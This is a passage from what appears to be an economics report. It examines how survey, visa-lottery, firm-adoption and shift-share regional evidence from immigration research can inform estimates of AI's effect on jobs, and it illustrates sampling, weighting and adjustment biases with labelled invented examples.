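The first two results are very close to the benchmark. An earlier calculation of the Budget Lab comparison with the trend removed excluded full conversion, but its interval came from 499 random resamples of the data. The exclusion disappeared when Meng and Chen used almost two million. They also say they made several choices about the data after seeing results. The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is weak evidence in either direction. The survey is consistent with full conversion, but it is more consistent with no job losses.

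The bound depends on AI use rising in proportion to exposure. Across the 22 broad groups of occupations that Meng and Chen compared, hours of AI use rose only about a quarter as steeply. The broad groups cannot show whether detailed occupations followed the same pattern, but if they did, exposed occupations would have done only about 3 percentage points more of their work with AI. Full conversion would then leave them only about 1 per cent behind, and the survey could exclude only losses nearly five times that size or larger.

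The calculation also assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, that exposed and less exposed occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and that AI in one group does not affect jobs in the other. If displaced workers take less exposed jobs, the measured loss is too large. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give an example of an error in the opposite direction. A firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones, and AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm gives that worker some of the others' work and dismisses one of the less skilled workers. The lost job is in the less exposed occupation, so comparing the two groups would make AI appear to protect exposed workers.

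Reported time savings may also be the wrong benchmark, because they come from people who use AI in their jobs. If a company's software answers customers with no employee involved, nobody reports the hours saved, so more jobs could be lost than if all the reported savings were converted into job cuts.

The survey results are also compatible with the payroll result. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll sample. If they held the same share of exposed jobs, a 19 per cent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment in those jobs by about 1.4 per cent, well within the survey's margin of error.

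Meng and Chen also used a large survey of employers to compare growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Again they found no significant effect but could not exclude full conversion. To exclude it, they would need a standard error, which measures the estimate's imprecision, between a half and two thirds smaller.

### How small samples can hide an effect

Immigration economists have had a related argument over null results. Studies comparing regions tended to find wage effects close to zero, and when other economists applied Borjas's comparison of skill groups to other countries, some found very little effect. Aydemir and Borjas (2011), in *Attenuation Bias in Measuring the Wage Impact of Immigration*, argued that small samples could explain many of these weak results.

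Economists estimate the immigrant share of each skill group from a sample, so chance makes some shares too high and others too low. Native wages respond to the real number of immigrants and not to these mistakes, so the mistakes weaken the measured link between immigration and wages. The skill-group method makes this much worse, because the changes it subtracts account for about 95 per cent of the variation in immigrant shares, while the sampling error remains. The fraction of the true effect that disappears is roughly

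[p(1 − p) / n] / [(1 − R²) × V]

where p is the average immigrant share, n the number of people sampled in each group, V the variance of the share across groups, and R² the proportion of that variance that the method subtracts. For the United States, Aydemir and Borjas use 0.1 for p, 0.004 for V and 0.95 for R². With 1,000 people in each group, the top of the fraction is 0.00009 and the bottom is 0.0002, so 45 per cent of the effect disappears. With 450 people, all of it does.

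They tested this on Canadian census files that covered at least a fifth of the population. They estimated the wage effect from the full files and then from 500 random samples at each of several smaller sizes. The table converts the results into wage changes using their factor of about 0.6.

| People per skill group | Fall in native wages when immigration adds 10 per cent to a group |
|---|---|
| 30,416 | 3.0% |
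| 7,001 | 2.8% |
| 1,400 | 2.1% |
| 140 | 0.5% |
| 14 | 0.1% |

Bohn and Sanders had used the much smaller public version of the Canadian census and concluded that immigration had little effect on wages. Aydemir and Borjas show that sampling error could have produced that result. Their own estimate is imprecise, though, and the fall in the top row could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.4 per cent, given the margin of error. Corrections for the bias from sampling error also fail in very small samples, where one of Aydemir and Borjas's corrections turned the estimated effect positive.

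Small samples do not always push an estimate towards zero. In Miami they made dropouts' wages noisy, which widened the margin of error but did not systematically shrink the estimated effect. The household surveys used to study AI are more like Miami in this respect, because researchers take the exposure score from elsewhere and use the survey only to count workers.

But errors in the score could have the same effect as errors in the immigrant share. Suppose AI cuts employment by 10 per cent in the occupations that use it and has no effect elsewhere. If a fifth of the workers in each group belong in the other, employment falls by 8 per cent in the "exposed" group and 2 per cent in the other, and the measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10. Meng and Chen caution that such errors reliably shrink the estimate only if they are unrelated to true AI use and to other influences on employment,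 which nobody has established. A larger survey would not remove this bias, because it comes from the score.

### Falling immigration while AI spreads

Immigration to the United States fell sharply while AI was spreading through American offices. *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (Edelberg, Veuger and Watson, 2026) estimates that 10,000 to 295,000 more people left the country in 2025 than arrived, the first net outflow in at least half a century. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a net inflow of about 400,000, mainly because it counted fewer deportations and assumed that tougher enforcement makes other immigrants less likely to leave, while Edelberg and her colleagues assume it makes them more likely to leave.

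Fewer arrivals mean that the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Edelberg and colleagues estimate that it needed well over 100,000 a month in 2022 to 2024, but only 20,000 to 50,000 a month in the second half of 2025. Employers added about 14,500 a month in that half-year. Most of the slowdown in hiring since 2023 is what we would expect from a workforce that had almost stopped growing, though somebody who compared only the hiring figures might blame AI for all of it. The consumption effect also reversed. Edelberg and colleagues estimate that immigrants spent $40 billion to $60 billion less in 2025 than in 2024.

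Falling immigration could also hide an effect of AI. The largest fall was among people whom officials let in at the border while their cases were pending, from 1.41 million in 2024 to about 70,000 in 2025. Many of them probably take work with little exposure to AI, such as building and cleaning, though this is an inference. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 people and would both have grown to 104. AI holds the first group to 101, and lower immigration holds the second to 101. A researcher would find no gap between them and wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Temporary visas also fell, by about a tenth, and some of those would have gone to people in exposed jobs such as programming, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

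The survey's weights are a further problem. Each respondent represents a couple of thousand people or more, and the Census Bureau sets the weights so that the totals match its population estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. It has no such totals for birthplace. The Bureau projected the 2025 population in late 2024, before anyone knew how far immigration would fall.

Suppose a survey has 50 native and 50 immigrant respondents, each standing for 1,000 people. Ten immigrants then leave the country, but the official total stays at 100,000. Each of the 90 remaining respondents now stands for 1,111 people, so the estimated number of natives rises from 50,000 to about 55,600, although no native has arrived. The estimated number of immigrants falls by only about 5,600, although 10,000 have left. If the ten had stayed in the country but refused to answer, the estimates would be the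 same, but the true fall would be zero.

Something like this happened in 2025. According to the National Foundation for American Policy (2026), a research group, the weights on Hispanic respondents rose by 8.1 per cent between January and December. Camarota and Zeigler of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, argue that a fall of 2.2 million in the survey's count of immigrants is very likely real (*Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, 2025). Edelberg and colleagues think estimates of this size are much too high, because the same data imply an implausible rise of more than 2 million in the US-born population.

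The survey's totals change abruptly when new population estimates arrive. In January 2025 they raised the measured adult population by about 3 million, according to Newsday. The next revision would have cut measured employment in December 2025 by 1.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026). Lower migration was only part of the reason, since the Census Bureau had also updated its figures on age, sex and race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not revise the earlier months, so comparing the published totals for 2025 and 2026 would show a large loss of jobs that did not happen.

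The new weights also affect exposed and less exposed occupations differently. They lowered estimated employment by 1.8 per cent for men and raised it by 0.2 per cent for women. Massenkoff and McCrory's most exposed workers were 16 percentage points more likely to be female than their unexposed ones, so this change alone would raise estimated employment in exposed jobs by about 0.3 per cent relative to the others. The weights raised estimated Asian employment by 7 per cent, and exposed workers were almost twice as likely to be Asian, which would add to the difference. The effect is small compared with the survey's margin of error, but it would hide part of any job loss caused by AI.

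Researchers can avoid much of the weighting problem by using rates instead of totals. The revision left the unemployment rate at 4.1 per cent, so it probably matters little to studies such as Fairlie and Wu's. For totals, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has an experimental series that spreads each correction over the months when the population changed. It plans to update the series for the 2026 revision. Payroll records from a fixed set of firms do not need population weights, though those firms may also have lost immigrant workers.

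None of this corrects for the real change in who is available to work. A simple check would be to repeat the unemployment comparisons for US-born workers only, since the survey records where people were born and an unemployment rate does not require an accurate count of them. But this would not remove the effect of US-born workers moving into jobs that immigrants would otherwise have taken, which could lower unemployment in less exposed occupations and make AI look more harmful.

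## Visa lotteries and firms that adopt AI

Nobody assigns people at random to jobs that AI can do, so surveys and payroll records can only compare occupations that already differed in other ways. Immigration economists have better evidence because American employers often request more visas than the law allows, and the government then allocates them by lottery. It has done this for H-1B visas, for foreign workers with at least a bachelor's degree, and for H-2B visas, for low-skilled work outside farming.

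A visa lottery picks winners at random, so winning and losing firms are alike on average before the draw, even in ways that nobody measured. An economist can compare them afterwards without finding a city similar to Miami or measuring the distance to a border crossing.

### One and a half fewer colleagues

An employer applying for an H-1B visa names the person it wants to hire, who can stay for three years, or longer if the employer renews. Companies can get up to 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. In 2005 and 2006 the government accepted applications as they came in until one day's applications exceeded the visas left, then drew lots among that day's applications. Companies could not predict which day that would be, so they could not file extra applications to improve their odds.

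In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) matched the results of these draws to the tax records of 2,750 firms. Firms that apply for more visas also win more, so they isolated luck by subtracting the number of visas each firm could expect to win from the number it won. If 55 per cent of applications win, a firm that applies for two visas can expect 1.1. Winning both gives it 0.9 more than expected, and winning neither gives it 1.1 fewer.

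Among firms with up to ten employees, each extra visa reduced the number of other workers by about 1.5 in the following year, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.2. That range includes one-for-one replacement, so the firms may not have shrunk, but they did not grow or patent more. The employment estimate for firms with up to 30 employees was similar.

Doran and colleagues doubt the claim, made by members of Congress to justify the visas, that American firms could not find such skills at home. Most H-1B applications were for computing jobs, and the salaries were closest to those of support technicians, not software engineers. In the smallest firms, an extra visa lowered payroll per employee by about $4,900 a year. There was some sign of higher profits, though the results for pay and profits varied with the method.

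### The 2007 lottery

In April 2007 employers sent in 123,480 applications in two days for the 65,000 ordinary visas, and the government put all the applications into one draw. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) covers about 20,000 of the firms that took part, with Census Bureau records of each worker's birthplace for about 13,500 of them.

Each lottery win increased a firm's employment by 0.83 workers, including the visa holder. Of these, 0.29 were immigrants with degrees, 0.10 were natives with degrees and 0.44 were people without degrees. The figure for native graduates could be anywhere from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.29, so a large loss is unlikely. Firms that won all their applications were 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business than firms that lost them all. Their revenue was more than 20 per cent higher, but closed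 firms count as having no revenue, so some of that gap reflects the winners' higher survival rate.

Winning a visa for a foreign graduate adds only 0.29 foreign graduates to a firm on average, partly because some of the workers who won visas never started. Those who did start may have taken the places of other immigrants. Many losing firms also found workers another way. Losing firms employed more young graduates from Mexico and Canada, who can come on a different visa, which suggests that the firms had hired them instead.

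Among people who already worked at the winning firms, young graduates who had joined recently earned 4 to 5 per cent more than their counterparts at losing firms, and workers without degrees earned 3 per cent more. Young native graduates who had been there longer earned 5 per cent less and were more likely to leave. They were a small group, and a count of the firm's native graduates would not reveal their losses.

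### Why the two lottery studies disagree

Doran and colleagues also analysed the 2007 lottery as a check on their main result. The table puts all the estimates on one scale by subtracting one worker, the visa holder, from the change in total employment.

| Study and lottery | Firms | Total workers per extra visa | Other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues, 2005–06 | Up to 10 employees | −0.5 | −1.5 |
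| Doran and colleagues, 2007 | Up to 10 employees | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doran and colleagues, 2007 | All sizes | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Mahajan and colleagues, 2007 | Up to 10 employees | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mahajan and colleagues, 2007 | All sizes | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Mahajan and colleagues think the studies differ mainly because they cover different firms. In the main draw of 2005, 63 per cent of the firms had already secured at least one H-1B worker earlier that year, and the average number secured was nearly 19. In 2007 every firm entered the draw without any of that year's visas. A first foreign specialist may keep a small company in business, but another one at a firm that already has many may only replace a different worker.

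That is a sensible explanation for the gap between 2005–06 and 2007, but the two teams also disagree about 2007 itself. Their 2007 estimates are within each other's margins of error for firms of all sizes combined, but not for firms with up to ten employees.

The likely reason is that in 2007 the government sent losing applications back without recording them, so both teams had to estimate how many visas each firm had applied for. They used a form that employers must file with the Department of Labor before they apply. Some employers file the form and never apply, so a firm that filed three forms, applied once and won looks as if it had lost twice. Mahajan and colleagues removed forms filed for other purposes and dropped firms with implausible records, such as seven forms and no wins. Even then, the firms' estimated win rate was 46 per cent, compared with a true rate of 53 per cent.

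Mahajan and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the 2020 lottery, for which the government kept every entry. Companies that won again employed more people and survived more often, with no significant change in the number of native graduates. This makes their result the better guide to the typical applicant, although their estimate of 0.83 is imprecise and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 1.7. For companies that already use many H-1B workers, the exact records from 2005 and 2006 are still the best evidence, and they suggest that H-1B workers replace other workers.

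The studies agree more about who is crowded out. The tax records that Doran and colleagues used do not show where workers were born, although Dustmann and Schönberg describe the result as a fall in native employment. When Doran and colleagues estimated workers' nationality, the results suggested that at least some of those crowded out were not US citizens. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the same estimates show no loss among natives.

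Later draws will be harder for economists to use. National Law Review's *DHS Announces Final Rule Establishing Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2025) reports that the government would favour better-paid jobs from February 2026. Foster's *USCIS to Implement a Weighted Selection System for H-1B Cap Petitions* (2025) says that a job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one. Winning applications will therefore offer higher wages than losing ones on average, so economists will have to compare applications at the same wage level.

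### Low-skilled workers on H-2B visas

In *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers*, Clemens and Lewis surveyed firms that had entered the 2021 H-2B lottery. They had written down their analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to choose a convenient sample afterwards, as critics said Borjas had done in his Miami study.

Firms that could hire 10 per cent more immigrants produced about 1.6 per cent more. Their employment of American workers did not fall, and may have risen by about 1 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise. The American Economic Association, whose journal published the study in July 2026, says more visas would also raise firms' investment and profits.

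Clemens and Lewis estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.8 to 2.2 between H-2B and American workers, so employers could not easily replace one group with the other. Mahajan and colleagues' results imply an elasticity of 4.3 between immigrant and native graduates within a firm. Both estimates are far below the 20 or so that Ottaviano and Peri found for the whole country. But whether native workers lose also depends on how much a firm's sales can grow, and a single firm can grow in ways a whole industry cannot.

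### Customers who come from rivals

In the rule s(σ − η), the elasticity of demand, η, is higher for one firm than for its whole industry. A firm that cuts its price alone draws customers from its competitors, but if every firm cuts its price, sales grow only as much as customers want more of the product. The same technology can therefore add jobs at the first firm to use it and reduce employment once every firm has it.

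In an invented industry, ten firms each employ 100 people to make 100 units. AI lets a firm make each unit with 12 per cent less labour and charge 6 per cent less. A firm that adopts it alone sells 24 per cent more, but three quarters of the extra sales are taken from the other nine firms, so the industry's total sales rise by only 0.6 per cent. If all ten adopt it, each sells 6 per cent more.

| Who adopts AI | Jobs at an adopter | Jobs at a firm without AI | Jobs in the industry |
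|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| One firm | 109 | 98 | 991 |
| All ten firms | 93 | – | 933 |

Comparing a firm that adopts AI with its rivals can suggest that AI raised employment by about 11 per cent, even when the industry has lost nine jobs. Choosing the adopter by lottery would not solve this problem, because firms that were alike before the draw would still compete afterwards. The gains that firms make from H-1B and H-2B visas may also come partly at their competitors' expense.

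Firm-level estimates can also overstate job losses. Doran and colleagues point out that people not hired by a lottery winner may find work elsewhere, so 1.5 fewer colleagues at one firm need not mean fewer jobs in the country. Comparing existing firms in a lottery also leaves out firms that never started. In an economic model in *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024), looser H-1B rules help young firms enter and survive, while older, less productive ones close.

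### Firms that chose to use AI

The best-known studies of AI adoption compare firms that decided for themselves whether to use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, and linked the answers to government registers of jobs and pay. They found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. Employment of young workers had declined, but not mainly at the workplaces that encouraged AI. According to Chandar, a September 2025 version of the study showed no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not.

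Hosseini and Lichtinger found nearly the opposite for the United States in 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if its job advertisements mentioned AI, and found that employment of young workers fell at adopters compared with other firms. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms whose work was more exposed to AI had cut entry-level hiring, although a firm can be exposed without using AI.

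Comparing firms that use H-1B visas with firms that don't can be very misleading about how the visas affect jobs. Firms that hired H-1B workers between 2003 and 2008 had an average of 423 employees and added about three workers a year, while American firms overall averaged 22 employees and added 0.2 a year. When Doran and colleagues followed each firm over time, they found that each new visa was associated with about one fewer other worker, which is much closer to the lottery result than the job creation that the simple comparison suggests.

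Following firms over time removes much of the error, but only if adopters and other firms would otherwise have changed in the same way. Hosseini and Lichtinger found some differences between the two groups before adoption. A company under pressure to cut costs might hire fewer graduates and also advertise for an AI specialist. The advertisement would mark the firm as an adopter, and the fall in young staff would look like a result of AI. The American evidence is therefore weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

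### What counts as adopting AI

Visas can be counted by worker, but there is no agreed unit for measuring AI adoption. Chandar notes that a Census Bureau survey put the share of American firms using AI at close to 10 per cent, while Ramp's records of business subscriptions put it at about 44 per cent. The Census Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, which may leave out office work, and 16 per cent of firms replied. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on technology, and its figure leaves out employees who use their own accounts.

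Job advertisements also miss many firms that use AI, because a firm can buy a chatbot subscription without hiring anyone to manage it. If 44 of 100 firms use AI and only ten mention it in advertisements, the comparison group includes 34 firms that use AI. That makes AI's effect look too small, as errors in exposure scores can.

The Danish measure has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because people can use a chatbot at work whether or not their employer encourages it. If they do so at nearly all firms, entry-level hiring could fall equally at firms that encourage it and firms that don't. Competition could also spread the decline, as in the industry where the nine firms without AI lost jobs too. Denmark's results are therefore good evidence that employers' encouragement made little difference, but weaker evidence that AI itself made little difference.

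Chandar suggests that the studies may disagree because of differences in the two countries' institutions, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods. The measures seem a likely reason, though nobody has tested this. An employer who recruits AI specialists is probably reorganising work, and so is more likely to need fewer beginners than one who merely tells staff to try a chatbot.

Counting junior employees also overlooks changes in their jobs, since two firms might hire equal numbers of beginners and give them quite different work. Wang and colleagues found that when employers moved away from senior jobs that AI could do, 71 per cent of the change came from advertising different jobs. For junior jobs, employers also rewrote the tasks.

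### A discount drawn by lot

Chandar would like an AI company to offer discounted subscriptions to randomly chosen firms and track employment at those firms and the rest. The experiment would ideally have started in the early days of AI and run for months or years. The discount would serve the same purpose as the visa lottery, because chance would decide which firms had a stronger reason to adopt AI.

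Some firms would turn down the discount and others would buy AI at full price, so economists would have to adjust for how many firms adopted AI because of the discount. Mahajan and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they calculated the effect of each visa. If half of the firms offered the discount adopted AI and 30 per cent of the others did, the discount would have changed the decision of one in five firms offered it. A 1 per cent fall in junior hiring among all the firms offered the discount would then mean a 5 per cent fall at the firms that adopted because of it.

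By the same arithmetic, the trial would need many firms, which makes it expensive. Junior hiring varies a great deal between firms. If the typical variation were 50 per cent, a trial with 1,000 firms in each group could detect only effects of more than about 22 per cent at the firms that changed their decision. With 20,000 firms in each group, it could detect effects of about 5 per cent. The AI company would also have to link its customers to payroll or tax records, and it would have a commercial interest in the result.

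Even a large trial would measure the effect of AI only at firms that a discount could persuade to adopt it. It would reveal little about a bank that would buy AI without the discount, or a builder that would not use it even for free. The lotteries of 2005 and 2007 suggest that this limit matters, since one more visa did not have the same effect as the first. Staff at many firms already use AI, so a trial that started now would mostly measure the effect of better or more AI, rather than of having any.

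Firms may also respond differently to a temporary discount than to a permanent fall in price. According to the American Economic Association's account of the H-2B study, firms unsure of getting visas from year to year invest too little, so the short-run results may understate the benefits. Similarly, an employer who expects an AI discount to end in a year has little reason to redesign jobs around AI, so the trial could miss both the job losses and the growth that a redesign would bring.

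The trial also would not show what happens when all firms have AI, because the firms without a discount would include the winners' competitors. The AI company could instead choose whole industries by lottery and offer the discount to every firm in them. Firms with the discount would then have fewer competitors without one to take customers from, and the result would be closer to the last row of the table of ten firms. But even when industries are finely divided, there are only a few hundred, and a trial with so few groups could detect only large effects.

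## Regional comparisons and shocks that keep arriving

Without a trial of that kind, economists usually compare regions to learn what happens when a whole market gains labour. A regional average includes both the firms that grew and the local rivals that lost customers to them. Most research on immigration and jobs uses this method, which has a weakness that AI is likely to make worse.

### Immigrants go where the work is

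Suppose two cities have 100,000 workers each, and wages fall by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent that immigration adds to a city's workforce. The first city receives 2,000 immigrants, so its wages fall by 1 per cent. The second has a factory boom that would have raised wages by 4 per cent, but the boom also attracts 6,000 immigrants, who lower wages by 3 per cent, so wages there rise by 1 per cent. A simple comparison of the two cities would wrongly suggest that immigration raises wages by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent it adds to the workforce.

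Immigrants also tend to settle near people from their own country, and economists use this to get round the problem. Suppose 6,000 of the 8,000 newcomers are Mexican and 2,000 are Polish. A generation earlier, 70 per cent of the two cities' Mexicans lived in the first city and 80 per cent of their Poles lived in the second. If newcomers followed the same pattern, 4,600 would go to the first city and 3,400 to the second. The factory boom has no influence on these predictions. The general formula is

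predicted inflow = sum over countries of (city's past share of that country's immigrants × new national arrivals from that country) / city's population

This is the shift-share design, in which the "shares" are the old settlement patterns and the "shifts" are the national arrivals. A local boom can still distort a comparison of two cities, but across a hundred cities, booms should be about as common where the predicted inflow is low as where it is high, so their effects should average out.

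Economists now use such designs for much more than immigration. According to *A practical guide to shift-share instruments* (2024), they make up about an eighth of the instruments in working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. An instrument is a variable that predicts a shock and is linked to the outcome only through that shock.

Dustmann and Schönberg give two conditions, either of which can make the method valid. The first is that past settlement patterns are unrelated to whatever else is changing wages now, which is more plausible if the patterns are decades old. The second is that immigrants come from many countries in independent waves, so that errors for individual countries cancel out. That is unlikely to hold in the United States, where Mexicans are such a large share of immigrants.

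### Wages still recovering from the last wave

*Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration* (Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler, 2018) describes a further problem that using old settlement patterns does not solve. After immigration lowers a city's wages, firms invest more, some workers move, and wages gradually recover. If the next wave of immigrants goes to the same cities, it arrives during the recovery, so a comparison of cities combines the fall in wages from the new wave with the recovery from the old one.

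In the invented example below, 1 per cent more arrivals always lowers wages by 0.5 per cent in the same decade, and wages recover fully in the next. Nothing else affects wages, and there was no immigration before the first decade.

| Decade | Arrivals, gateway city | Arrivals, quiet city | Wage change, gateway city | Wage change, quiet city | Apparent effect of 1% more arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
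| First | 10% | 2% | −5% | −1% | −0.5% |
| Second | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 6% | 2% | +2% | 0% | +0.5% |

The regional comparison gives the right answer only in the first decade. In the second, new arrivals lower the gateway city's wages by 5 per cent, but wages also regain the 5 per cent they lost earlier, so they end the decade unchanged. In the third, fewer people come while wages are again recovering from a large wave, so immigration seems to raise pay.

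Jaeger and his colleagues show that, if wages eventually recover in full and the same cities keep attracting immigrants, the usual method gives

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − r)

where r compares how closely the predictions track the previous decade's arrivals with how closely they track the current decade's. In the table, r is 0, then 1, then 2.

In the United States, r has been close to or above 1. Across 109 metropolitan areas, the correlation between each decade's predicted arrivals and the previous decade's has been 0.96 to 0.99 since the 1980s. The predictions even matched the previous decade's actual arrivals better than the ones they were meant to predict. Unsurprisingly, the usual method gives unstable results. For arrivals equal to 1 per cent of a city's population, it gives a 0.34 per cent fall in wages in the 1970s and a 0.40 per cent rise in the 1980s. Using even older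 settlement patterns does not help, because the same cities were popular throughout.

### Telling two waves apart

Jaeger and colleagues address this by estimating the effects of the current and previous decades' arrivals together. They predict both from the same old settlement pattern, so the two predictions differ only if the mix of countries immigrants come from has changed. In their data this happened once, after a law that took effect in 1968 replaced quotas that had favoured British, German and Irish immigrants. The share of newcomers from Canada and Europe fell from 41 per cent in the 1960s to 17 per cent in the 1970s.

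For the 1970s, the usual method, based on settlement patterns from 1960, gives an estimate that arrivals equal to 1 per cent of a city's population lowered wages by 0.43 per cent. With the remedy, the estimated fall is 0.90 per cent, and the same number of arrivals in the 1960s raised wage growth in the 1970s by 0.69 per cent. On the remedy's estimates, arrivals equal to 5 per cent of a city's population would have lowered its wages by about 4.5 per cent relative to other cities, and about three quarters of that loss would have been recovered over the following decade.

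The loss of 0.90 per cent is nearly three times the worst case in the standard model, and it depends on a single unusual decade. When Jaeger and colleagues give large cities more weight, the estimate falls to 0.41 per cent and could be due to chance. The pattern across groups is more convincing than the exact size of the loss. Wages fell most, by 1.3 per cent, among people aged 30 or under with no more than a high school education, who probably faced the most competition from newcomers.

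The remedy does not work for later decades because the mix of countries has barely changed since the 1970s, so the two predictions are almost identical. In a later draft, *Shift-Share Instruments and Dynamic Adjustments* (2018), Jaeger and colleagues warn that any shift-share design has this weakness if the outcome adjusts slowly and the national trends do not change abruptly.

### Regional studies of AI

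Economists have used shift-share designs to study AI because they had little information about how much each town used it. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) covers 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Huang calculated each zone's exposure by combining its mix of industries in 2010 with the percentage of American firms in each industry that used AI in 2021. If half of a zone's workers are in an industry where 6 per cent of firms use AI, and half are in one where 2 per cent do, the zone's exposure is 4 per cent.

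Booming firms may be quicker to buy AI, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is. Huang therefore predicted each zone's exposure from its industries in 1990 and from AI use by European firms, which American booms should not affect much. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of people in work fell by 1.25 percentage points more, and average wages by 3 per cent more, in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

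In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2023), Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues also found that employment fell between 2000 and 2020 in zones more exposed to AI. They measured exposure by the growth of occupations whose job advertisements ask for machine-learning and data software. Employment fell most among low-skilled and production workers and grew among the best paid. Huang objects that AI specialists may not live where firms use what they build. In the 2000s, growth in these occupations may also have reflected ordinary software more than AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues adjusted for computers and industrial robots, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

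Almost all the data in both studies predate generative AI. Huang's definition of AI includes machine vision and driverless warehouse vehicles, and the job losses were concentrated in manufacturing and low-skilled services. Language models are better at office work, so neither study is a good guide to how chatbots have affected jobs.

Huang also calculated a national effect, using a model in which zones trade with each other. If AI lowers costs by 27 per cent, one more adopter in every thousand firms raises the share of people in work by 0.14 points, because higher incomes create demand for work that AI cannot do. The zones that use the most AI still do worse than the others, so the relative and total effects have opposite signs. If the cost savings are small, displacement outweighs the new demand and the share can fall by 0.20 points.

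The sizes of the estimated effects are less believable. In the same model, one more adopter per thousand firms changes wages by between −0.8 and +1.0 per cent. At those rates, 50 more adopters per thousand would change wages by between −40 and +50 per cent, so the estimates cannot be extended to the much larger growth in AI use since 2021.

### New models before the last one is absorbed

Surveys cited by Meng and Chen found that employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, depending on the survey date. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours.

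If all the saved time counted as extra labour, the higher figure would mean that AI had added about 2.2 per cent to the American workforce in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, or 0.6 per cent a year. Immigrants who came during the 1990s made up 4.4 per cent of the population in 2000, or about 0.4 per cent for each year of the decade. By this rough measure, AI has spread faster than immigrants arrived in the busiest decade that Jaeger and colleagues studied, but not many times faster. The measure leaves out fully automated work and may count saved time that workers did not use to produce more.

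Labour markets adjust much more slowly than software changes. Jaeger and colleagues cite research on Israel in which the effect of skilled immigration on native wages took five to seven years to disappear. They also cite studies of post-war Germany and of France after Algerian independence in which adjustment took a decade or more. In about three years, AI developers have gone from chatbots to models that reason through problems step by step, and then to agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Each generation has been useful for some of the same work, such as writing and programming.

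Repeated shocks could mislead researchers. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every year and lowers employment in exposed occupations by 3 per cent, while a third of the existing shortfall disappears each year as workers and firms adjust.

| Year | Shortfall in employment | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | −3.0 points |
| 2 | 5.0% | −2.0 points |
| 3 | 6.3% | −1.3 points |
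| 4 | 7.2% | −0.9 points |
| 5, with no new generation | 4.8% | +2.4 points |

An economist who compared the third and fourth years might conclude that AI had almost stopped eliminating jobs, although the fourth generation did as much harm as the first. One who studied only the fifth year might think AI was creating jobs. Measuring from the start avoids these mistakes, but the 7.2 per cent still combines the effects of four shocks at different stages of recovery.

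The payroll gap for young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it. New harm arriving faster than old harm fades would widen the gap this way, but so would a single cause that kept growing.

Jaeger and colleagues could separate two waves of immigrants because the second came from different countries. The equivalent for AI would be a generation of models that affected different occupations from the previous one. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) takes a step in this direction by scoring occupations again for each generation, from chatbots to agents, and comparing occupations whose exposure rose by different amounts. It reports changes in the make-up of the workforce but not in total employment. Its data include only two quarters of the agent era, and some of the measured effect comes from steady hiring of young people in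 health care and other in-person services rather than from losses in exposed work. The method would fail if every generation raised exposure in the same occupations, just as Jaeger and colleagues' method fails for immigration after the 1970s.

### A shock that reaches every region

Regional comparisons work best when a shock hits some places much harder than others, as the growth of Chinese imports (the "China shock") did in the 1990s and 2000s. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI had only about 1.2 times the average.

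Ratios alone can mislead because far more people are exposed to AI than to Chinese import competition. About 5 per cent of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 percentage points of output. On the group's broadest measure, 27 per cent are in jobs where AI could do at least half of the tasks. As a rough illustration, the table applies the group's ratios to those percentages, on the assumption that a zone loses 1 per cent of its jobs for every 10 per cent of its workers who are highly exposed.

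| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed workers, average zone | 5% | 27% |
| Highly exposed workers, top ten zones | 29% | 32% |
| Jobs lost, average zone | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Jobs lost, top ten zones | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gap between the two | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

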